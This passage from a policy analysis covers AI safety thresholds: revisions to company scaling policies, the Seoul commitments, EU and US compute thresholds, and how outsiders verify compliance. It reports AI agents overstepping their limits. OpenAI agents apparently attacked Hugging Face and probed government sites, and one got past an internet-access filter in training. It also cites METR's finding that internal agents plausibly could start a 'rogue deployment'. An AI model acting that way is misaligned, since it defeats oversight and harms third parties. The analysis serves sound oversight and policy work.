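|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024:** longer testing interval, no sixfold buffer, self-replication threshold downgraded, AI research threshold added | Seven months before its first level 3 release | Mostly looser | Rushed tests were worse, and nobody could calculate the buffer |
| **Google DeepMind, February 2025:** security levels recommended for each threshold, adoption may depend on rivals | About a month before a Gemini model set off an early warning for cyberattacks | Mixed | Safeguards protect society only if other developers have them too |
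| **Anthropic, March 2025:** no deadline for defining the next level's evaluations | 52 days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| **OpenAI, April 2025:** clause on rivals | Three months before its first "high" model in biology | Looser | A rival's unsafe release would change the overall risk |
| **Anthropic, May 2025:** sophisticated insiders excluded from the security standard | Eight days before Claude Opus 4 | Looser | Insider theft adds little to the biological danger |
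| **Google DeepMind, September 2025:** threshold for harmful manipulation added, reviews extended to some internal use | Six months after the cyber warning | Stricter | New risks needed covering |
| **Anthropic, February 2026:** pledge to pause dropped, risk reports added | Two weeks after it struggled to rule out its nearest research threshold | Looser on stopping, stricter on disclosure | One company cannot meet the higher levels alone |
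| **Anthropic, July 2026:** research threshold narrowed | Four months before it declared the threshold met | Looser | The threshold should catch only progress that is likely to keep accelerating |

Most of the loosening came shortly before a threshold would have taken effect. Companies may have been escaping requirements that had become inconvenient, or they may have been examining the requirements closely for the first time, because companies often don't work out the details of a security standard until they have to implement it. If closer examination were the whole explanation, it would probably have revealed about as many requirements that were too weak as too strong. The clearest tightening, by Google DeepMind in September 2025, mainly added new thresholds and did not make it harder to proceed past one that a model was approaching. This pattern suggests that companies were avoiding inconvenient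 requirements, but the table contains only eight changes, and critics look harder for loosening than for tightening.

The July 2026 change is the best evidence against the cynical explanation. Anthropic decided that its acceleration threshold would not be crossed if AI made research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. The change made the threshold harder to meet, and came a week before the cut-off date for the models that METR thought might already have crossed it. Yet in November Anthropic declared the threshold met. By then this no longer obliged the company to pause, so the declaration may also support Karnofsky's claim that companies assess their models more honestly when the consequences are milder.

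### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR counted twelve published policies, each from one of the twenty signatories. METR counted none from the other eight, which include Mistral AI, IBM and Samsung.

Some of the companies that did publish policies were late or vague. Elon Musk's xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit, said it would finish within three months, and published the final version in August 2025, about three months late. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded all twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Its paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports scores between 8% and 35% and finds that companies generally failed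 to specify the capability at which they would pause.

The promise not to develop or deploy is harder to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and no signatory has announced that it could not keep a model's risks below one. But Anthropic's version 3.0 is difficult to reconcile with that promise, because Anthropic now accepts that it might continue with a model whose risks exceed what it thinks the industry should allow, if its competitors would go ahead regardless. Anthropic could reply that, under the Seoul text, each company decides what counts as an intolerable risk. That may be correct, but then a signatory can keep the promise by changing the threshold.

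The Seoul commitments did more to make companies write safety policies than to make them accept limits. They set a public deadline for publishing a policy, anyone could check whether a company had done so, and most signatories published one. They included no similar deadline or public check for decisions to stop developing or deploying a model.

### Effects that outsiders do not see

A list of revisions also omits times when a threshold worked without attracting attention. A company might choose a less risky training method, hire security staff a year earlier, or keep a model in testing for another month, and never mention that its policy was the reason.

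Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. He says researchers prioritized the necessary classifiers largely because of the policy. Other teams then had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap, and handle customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. When people later argued about weakening the safeguards, he adds, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

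He is less sure that all of this was the best use of people's time. He suspects that the policy drew attention toward protecting model weights and away from many small improvements in ordinary security. A threshold can change a company's behavior for the worse, particularly if the company set it before understanding the danger.

The effect of these policies is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, which Anthropic counts as a success, but both companies also faced pressure from governments and their own staff. Comparing companies that have thresholds with companies that don't helps little, because the two groups also differ in size, in how advanced their models are and in how much they worry about catastrophe. A harmful effect would be just as hard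 to detect, because if the pressure Karnofsky felt had led a developer to choose easier tests, its published results would only show a model below the threshold.

Outsiders can see that companies applied thresholds when the required safeguards were achievable, as when they activated biology safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic says it did this without undue burden. The promise it gave up might have stopped it for years.

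### Stopping without a number

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI stopped work several times for reasons that had little to do with a preset threshold. On 20 July it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios, it announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and would rewrite its safety rules. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

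On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September the company had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models in which the models could use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

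Three days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions count in favour of judgement. OpenAI gave up time and probably a good deal of money, and it reacted to behaviour that a threshold for biology or training loss would not have covered. A developer that had agreed to stop only at a log-perplexity of 0.70 would have had no obligation to stop when agents broke into another company.

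But the August and September pauses came after something had gone wrong. A limit set in advance is meant to stop the developer before the break-in, and this time the delay harmed Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided for itself when to continue. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next escape it reported came 23 days later, so its confidence in August seems to have been premature. A restart condition that outsiders had agreed on and could test might have prolonged the pause.

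The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and held the model back before the public could use it. But the news came eight days after an escape, when a release that went wrong would have hurt the company more than usual. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have held the model back after a summer without incidents, with a rival about to launch.

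OpenAI's pause that August in some internal work on the first Astra model also followed from a threshold it had set in advance, the "critical" level for cybersecurity. In February, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier company would stop or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. The partial pause comes closest to a counterexample, but it lasted less than a month, and the longer or broader stops followed incidents.

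## How governments write, apply and change numerical thresholds

A threshold in law has a clear advantage over one in a company's policy because the developer cannot rewrite it when its own model comes close. Governments have been writing such thresholds since 2023 and, like the companies, chose their numbers before anyone had established where serious danger begins. They have nearly always used the numbers to trigger extra duties. A developer whose model passes 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP has to test, report or publish more than other developers, but it may continue training.

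### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold than any American law. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer therefore starts by estimating its compute. Under guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025, it must count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining. It can base the estimate on its hardware (the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran) or on the size of the model and its training text. The guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30%. If a developer estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25, and that whole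 range is above the threshold. If it estimates 9 × 10^24, the true figure could be almost 1.2 × 10^25, so the model could be above the threshold even though the estimate is below it.

Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model passes the threshold or when they know that it will, whichever is earlier. Developers allocate their compute in advance, so they will often have to notify the Commission before training is finished.

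With its notification, the developer may argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, it might show that much of the training was a failed experiment and that the model does badly on standard tests. The developer has to prove this to the Commission's satisfaction, so a weak or unclear argument leaves the presumption in place. Unlike several company policies, the EU's rules therefore specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

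The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It can consider test results, the training data and how widely people use the model, including whether it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a distilled model that gained most of its abilities from a larger one with a small fraction of the compute.

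Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission could stop a particular model by restricting access to it, but it would have to act on what it learned about that model, since passing the 10^25 threshold does not automatically block a model.

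### Why 10^25, and why it has not moved

Negotiators agreed on the figure in December 2023. In a Q&A published at the time, the Commission explained that the figure captured the most advanced models then in existence, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of models above that level well enough, so the lack of a threat analysis was part of the argument for setting a threshold.

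Three years later, many models exceed the threshold, though counts differ. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) cites a count of more than 30 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. A month earlier, Tech Jacks Solutions had cited a count of 12 from the same group. The higher count is more plausible because Epoch had already published a count of over 30 in mid-2025. Any count rests largely on outside estimates, because developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute.

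The Commission can change the figure without a new law. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold by "delegated act" when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six.

The Commission has not yet used this power to change the threshold. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. Legislators then amended the Act itself through a law known as the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI.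 It did not delay the duties for the largest models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* notes, and the consolidated text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

The Act gives reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and GPT-4 is no longer one of those. On this reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier so that the Commission can concentrate on the few models that nobody understands yet. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it. If algorithmic progress has made training three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would match one that needed about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2023, more than ten times the usual estimate for GPT-4. If GPT-4 was worrying enough to justify special duties, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP today should be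 more worrying.

The right threshold depends on whether it is meant to identify the leading developers or dangerous models. In 2023 one number could do both, because only the leading developers had models that might be dangerous. The Commission could now keep 10^25 for a light duty such as notification and add a higher threshold for the most demanding tests. Without a threat analysis, though, it would be guessing at the higher number, much as negotiators guessed at 10^25.

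### The American 10^26

The first American threshold was explicitly provisional. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected its weights and its safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. These numbers were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the Secretary would update regularly.

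President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave no reason for setting its threshold at 10^26 operations. The figure was about five times the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and no publicly known model had reached it, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed its own rule. A president can remove a threshold set by executive order as quickly as it was created, and probably few developers changed their plans because of this one.

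The order's numerical threshold remained in use after the order ended. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Illinois uses the same threshold, as do California and New York. None of the three states adopted the order's lower threshold for biological models, although it was the part of the order that best fitted a specific danger.

California tried first, with *SB 1047* in 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut it down, and the developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject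 to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. If the agency had missed its deadline, the original threshold would have stayed in force.

Because of its cost test, the bill would have covered fewer models of a given size as computing got cheaper, even if nobody had revised it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that training a model with 10^26 operations cost $120 million in 2024 and that prices then fell by 30%. The same training run would cost $84 million, and the bill would no longer cover the model. Any law that requires both a quantity of compute and a fixed minimum cost would have the same effect.

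Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Hooker makes much the same objection to compute thresholds. The veto left the state without a threshold for another year.

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes this as a strategic shift after criticism of SB 1047's mandates. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold, which a count of pretraining alone would miss. It also covers a developer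 as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

SB 53 requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Any of these developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year counts as "large" and must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

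New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's law, because legislators replaced the version they passed in 2025 before it took effect. Like SB 1047, the 2025 version would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it defined large developers by their spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for a single model and $100 million in total. The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million and omits both the ban and the distillation clause. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

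Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law in July 2026 with the same two thresholds. Its main addition, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is that large developers must commission a yearly independent third-party audit from 2028. They must also publish their risk frameworks from that year.

Few companies are affected so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported in July that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If the analysts are right, the states will face the same problem as the Commission about two years later.

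| | Compute | Money test | Who can change the number | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | None | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | None; "when necessary" |
| **Executive Order 14110** (revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Secretary of Commerce | "Regular", with no fixed date |
| **California SB 1047** (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, with a board's approval | Yearly from 2027 |
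| **California SB 53** | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Legislature | Yearly advice from 2027 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | 10^26 | As in California | Legislature | Yearly advice from 2028 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | 10^26 | As in California | Legislature | Yearly advice from 2029 |

### What a revenue test does

Legislators use revenue tests for two reasons unrelated to danger. Paperwork that a company with billions in sales can easily handle might force a university group or start-up to close, and existing tax and accounting records show who exceeds the threshold.

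A revenue threshold can miss a company that builds a very capable model before it sells anything. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns nothing for two years. Under the three state laws, it would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but it would not need a framework for catastrophic risks. The laws also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earned $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in January 2028.

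California's legislators seem to have known that SB 53 left a gap. They wrote in its opening findings that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

### Binding developers to their own thresholds

The three state laws require large developers to define, in their frameworks, the levels of capability at which a model becomes dangerous, and to explain how they test for them. None of the laws sets such a level itself. The states can therefore act before the threat analysis is finished, because they leave that analysis to the companies.

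It also makes a large developer's published framework legally binding. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original figures were ten times higher, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

A developer can still rewrite its framework, but California requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If that rule had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have narrowed its security standard on the 14th, released Claude Opus 4 on the 22nd and published its reasons as late as 13 June. SB 53 was in force when the company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, and nothing in the law's text would have prevented that. The states have improved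 on voluntary policies by making it illegal to break a threshold quietly, but they have not solved the time-inconsistency problem. Requiring developers to publish changes 30 days in advance would help more, because critics could object before a developer relied on the new wording.

New York and Illinois have one provision in the form of a limit. It bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Developers can easily meet this condition because the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details. The provision creates a register of who is building such models and does not depend on how dangerous the models are.

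### Proposals for a federal threshold

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The most detailed proposal from a developer is Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June.

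Anthropic would return to the lower European figure and add a financial test. A developer would meet this test with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. The spending criterion would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales. The revenue criterion counts only AI revenue, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales would not become a covered developer by training one large model.

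Covered developers would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would review it. If the evaluator found that a developer's models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards, an agency might be able to bar the developer from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem. Anthropic lists this as one of several possible approaches. Under this approach, the compute threshold would be used only to determine which developers must test their models, and any restriction on deployment would depend on the evaluator's findings.

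An agency would review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. The framework does not specify whether the agency could, without asking Congress, change the criteria or replace them with the capability threshold that Anthropic thinks may make sense later.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not ask for this sooner. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but unclear how the danger would appear or how to test for it. In his view, a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless requirements while missing the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required only disclosure, and expected the evidence they produced to inform stricter laws. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had arrived, and he compared the regulation he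 wanted with that of aircraft.

This is a reasonable defence of waiting, but waiting may be useful only for a short time. In the same essay he advised against writing rules for more powerful systems because it was too early to design good ones. Five months later he was asking for some of those rules, including capability thresholds that could block training. Congress would have had to draft, debate and pass a law within those five months to keep pace with this chief executive's view of which rules were premature.

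### Four ways to change a number

Governments can revise a threshold by passing a new statute, giving an agency the power to change it, scheduling a review, or writing a formula that changes it automatically.

Changing a threshold by passing a new statute gives it the most legitimacy but usually takes the longest. New York did this within months because the governor had negotiated the changes as part of signing the original act. But a legislature that reopens a law to adjust one number can change everything else in it. New York's amendment replaced a compute-cost test that was arguably out of place, but it also cut the penalties by 90% and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Supporters of a strict law may therefore prefer to keep a bad threshold rather than reopen the law.

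Delegated power avoids that risk because the agency can change only the number, and it can do so within months. But Europe's experience suggests that having the power is not enough. The Commission has been able to amend the 10^25 threshold since the Act came into force in August 2024 and has not done so, even though governments asked it to. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting to the market and giving companies legal certainty. A developer planning next year's model wants to know now whether the rules will apply to it, and every revision makes that harder to predict.

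A scheduled review at least requires someone to check whether a threshold is still appropriate. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions in SB 53 still fit the most advanced AI models. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature may ignore them, though it will have to do so publicly.

SB 53 also sets criteria for the department's definition. As far as possible, the test should be simple, developers should be able to determine before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. A compute threshold meets all three criteria fairly well, unlike a capability threshold. The criteria therefore favor compute, which may get in the way if California later wants to follow Anthropic's suggestion and measure capability. They are sensible for deciding who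 must file reports, but they would be a poor guide to deciding which models are too dangerous to release. For that decision, a measure closely tied to the harm may be worth using even if it is hard to apply.

None of these laws has a formula that automatically adjusts its compute threshold. The nearest thing is a footnote in Anthropic's framework that adjusts the $500 million for inflation. Lawmakers writing a formula for compute would have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Suppose a law set its threshold at one-tenth of the largest training run known to the regulator. If that run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and the law might still cover about the same number of companies. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered, although it would be no safer than before. A formula that lowered the threshold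 each year to allow for better algorithms would keep that model covered but would bring in more and more small developers.

American export controls on computers show what the first kind of adjustment can lead to. In 1998 exporters had to notify the government before they sold computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to countries such as China and Russia. Presidents repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers exceeded it, and by early 2002 it had reached 190,000 MTOPS. A 3,000 MTOPS computer was just as useful for designing weapons in 2002 as in 1998, but by then so many people sold one that controlling it was pointless. The threshold had come to depend on what the government could enforce. The same could happen to AI thresholds if regulators raise them whenever they cover too many models.

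SB 1047 combined these methods better than any law now in force. It set an initial number, scheduled yearly revisions by an agency, subject to a second body's approval, and kept the old number if the agency did nothing. This process might be more elaborate than a reporting rule needs, but it would suit a limit, where leaving an outdated number in place or loosening it in a hurry could do much more damage.

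### One model under each regime

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The developer sells its models in Europe and America. Last year it earned $800 million from AI and spent $600 million on research.

| Regime | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25, then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
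| **Executive Order 14110**, had it survived | Nothing, unless it trained the model mainly on biological sequence data |
| **SB 1047**, had it passed | Nothing |
| **California, New York and Illinois** | Nothing |
| **Anthropic's proposed framework** | Publish a safety framework, system cards and six-monthly risk reports, hire an independent evaluator and report incidents within 15 days |

None of the laws in the table that are now in force requires the developer to test the model if it sells only in America. If it also sells in Europe, it will have to do the work required there, and Americans may benefit from that work.

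If the developer then spends another 7 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, its total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Because its revenue is above $500 million, it then owes the fuller set of duties in the states. If it had planned the extra training from the start, California would have treated it as a frontier developer from the first day of pretraining. If it limited the extra training to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, its total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just below the threshold, and nothing in the three state laws would prevent it from choosing that figure to avoid crossing it.

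A smaller company that trained the same 3.6 × 10^25 model, with $100 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending, would have the same duties in Europe, but neither Anthropic's framework nor the state laws would cover it. If it later passed 10^26, the states would require only the short report on each model, honest statements about catastrophic risk and prompt disclosure of incidents.

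All of these regimes would let both companies train the model, but MIRI's draft treaty would forbid it because the run uses 36 times the compute the treaty would allow.

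## How outsiders can check that a threshold has been respected

A developer that stops training at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold, can look up its own total. Outsiders have to trust that figure or find other evidence, as they do for a limit on training loss or a promise to wait. This matters because rivals act on what they can see. In the two-developer example, a conditional promise kept both developers below the limit only if each had at least an even chance of noticing when the other crossed it.

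### A delay that nobody outside saw

The developer's own statement is the weakest evidence, although the developer can make it at any stage, even before training. Anthropic has described its postponed pretraining run to two different audiences, and those accounts show how much such a statement can establish.

Anthropic told investors about a training delay before it told the public. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it wrote that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company wanted to protect its weights and intellectual property better against theft. On 30 November, Amodei told the public that the start had moved by at least six weeks, from November to January, and gave better alignment as a second reason.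 WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches treats these as one delay, which fits the dates, though Anthropic has not published the day training would have begun. A move from 30 November to 11 January would be six weeks, and one from 1 November to 31 January would be thirteen.

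Tech Trenches raises the main objection, which is that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. If a new data centre opened late, the developer could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure, and outsiders could not tell the difference.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered this directly. Tech Trenches partly answers it by conceding that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so it believes the company did move something. That risk is a good reason to think there was a delay of more than a month, but it is little evidence of the exact length or the motive. Amodei has added details that many employees could contradict. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These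 details make the story more plausible, but they also come from Anthropic.

### Reports that a regulator can compare

If Anthropic had told a regulator last summer that it would begin pretraining on a particular day in November, the regulator would have known when to check. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes such reports. Before a frontier training run, a company would give the expected start and end dates, the compute in FLOP, the location and power of the cluster, the expected capabilities and any threshold the model might approach. It would also name the teams that will test the model and say how many weeks they will have.

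Reports of planned training runs come earlier than almost any other evidence, and a regulator can check their figures against each other. Suppose a developer reports that a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP will occupy 100,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips could do about 5.2 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the regulator should ask why the developer plans to use less than 10% of their capacity.

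A company that lies carefully would make its numbers agree, for example by reporting 14 days instead of 60. The regulator would then need evidence from someone else, such as the electricity supplier. Companies may also object that disclosing dates and compute would reveal their plans to competitors. Belfield's answer is to share the sensitive parts only with trusted bodies such as the home government.

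A report can also be accurate but describe the wrong policy. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own scaling policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". A regulator who checks only the legal document may miss a breach of the company's own policy.

### Counting chips

Outsiders can estimate compute without the developer's help if they know how many chips it used and for how long. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the time and the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. For 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation, the rate is

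100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second.

At 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, a training run passes 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days. Outsiders rarely know the hardware's utilisation, and this estimate depends heavily on it.

| Utilisation | Days needed to pass 10^26 FLOP | Total after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 58 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| **30%** | 39 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
| **40%** | 29 | 1.04 × 10^26 |
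| **50%** | 23 | 1.3 × 10^26 |

An inspector who knew for certain that all 100,000 chips had run for 30 days still could not tell whether the developer had crossed the threshold, because the total computation also depends on utilisation. It depends on the number format too, since many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers. A developer training in such a format at 40% utilisation would reach the threshold in only 14 or 15 days. An inspector can avoid guessing by assuming 100% utilisation. At that rate, the chips need 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations in the original, more precise format, so any shorter run in that format is certainly below the threshold.

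Splitting the work also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose the developer uses the same chips for three runs of ten days each, at 40% utilisation. Each run takes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the runs produce three separate models, each is well below the threshold. If each run continues from the weights of the one before, the result is a single model trained with 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. Electricity use is the same in both cases. A law can count all later training towards the total, as California's does, but the state still has to find out which case applies. A developer could also spread one run over four sites with 25,000 chips each, and somebody watching a single site would see only a quarter of it.

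Large clusters are hard to hide. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Belfield notes that satellites can often spot on-site gas turbines or a connection to a nearby power plant. He also argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training, so it will become increasingly obvious where companies train their largest models. Aditya Sinha disagrees, writing in The New Indian Express that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Sinha is probably closer to the truth now, because companies use enormous amounts of computation to serve customers and can move the same chips between the two jobs. Because chips can be reassigned this way, nobody could have confirmed Anthropic's delay by looking for idle ones.

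Financial records reveal total capacity. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it will pay about $3.1 billion a month for computing from SpaceX's AI business once all of it is available, which Anthropic expected in December (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). If a chip like those in the example rented for $3 an hour (a made-up price), that would pay for about 1.4 million chips, which together could pass 10^26 FLOP in roughly two days. A 10^26 run could therefore use less than 7% of a month's capacity under this one contract. Chip and power records can show that a small company has not crossed a threshold, but they are much less useful for the largest developers, the ones most limits are aimed at.

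### Letting outsiders test the model

Counting chips doesn't show what a model can do, so checking a capability threshold requires testing the model itself. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, outside groups examined risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work.

Some testers now have access to models that companies use only internally. For *Frontier Risk Report*, its first assessment of this type, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without people knowing. Tests limited to models awaiting release could have missed this.

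Outsiders can test a model only once it exists, which is too late to enforce a limit on starting a training run. Testers also depend on the company to give them the right version. If the company trains the model further after the tests, the results may no longer apply. A group that needs the company's permission to publish cannot reassure the public much, since readers don't know which results, if any, the company held back.

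More access also creates risks. According to Hindustan Times' account of the prospectus, four Anthropic models reached real computer systems during tests because an outside testing partner had left internet access on against instructions. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An organisation that holds the secrets of several leading developers is an obvious target, so a programme of outside testing has to pay for the testers' security too.

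### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can watch the work as it happens, which solves several of these problems. In his September essay, Amodei promised a team of outsiders desks, access badges, company laptops and permissions mostly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express quoted him as wanting them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts". Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

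Anthropic has since given this access to six METR researchers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, and has waived its right to block what they publish. It may ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

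OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, on narrower terms than Anthropic's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
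| **METR, at Anthropic** | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic may request removals in narrow categories |
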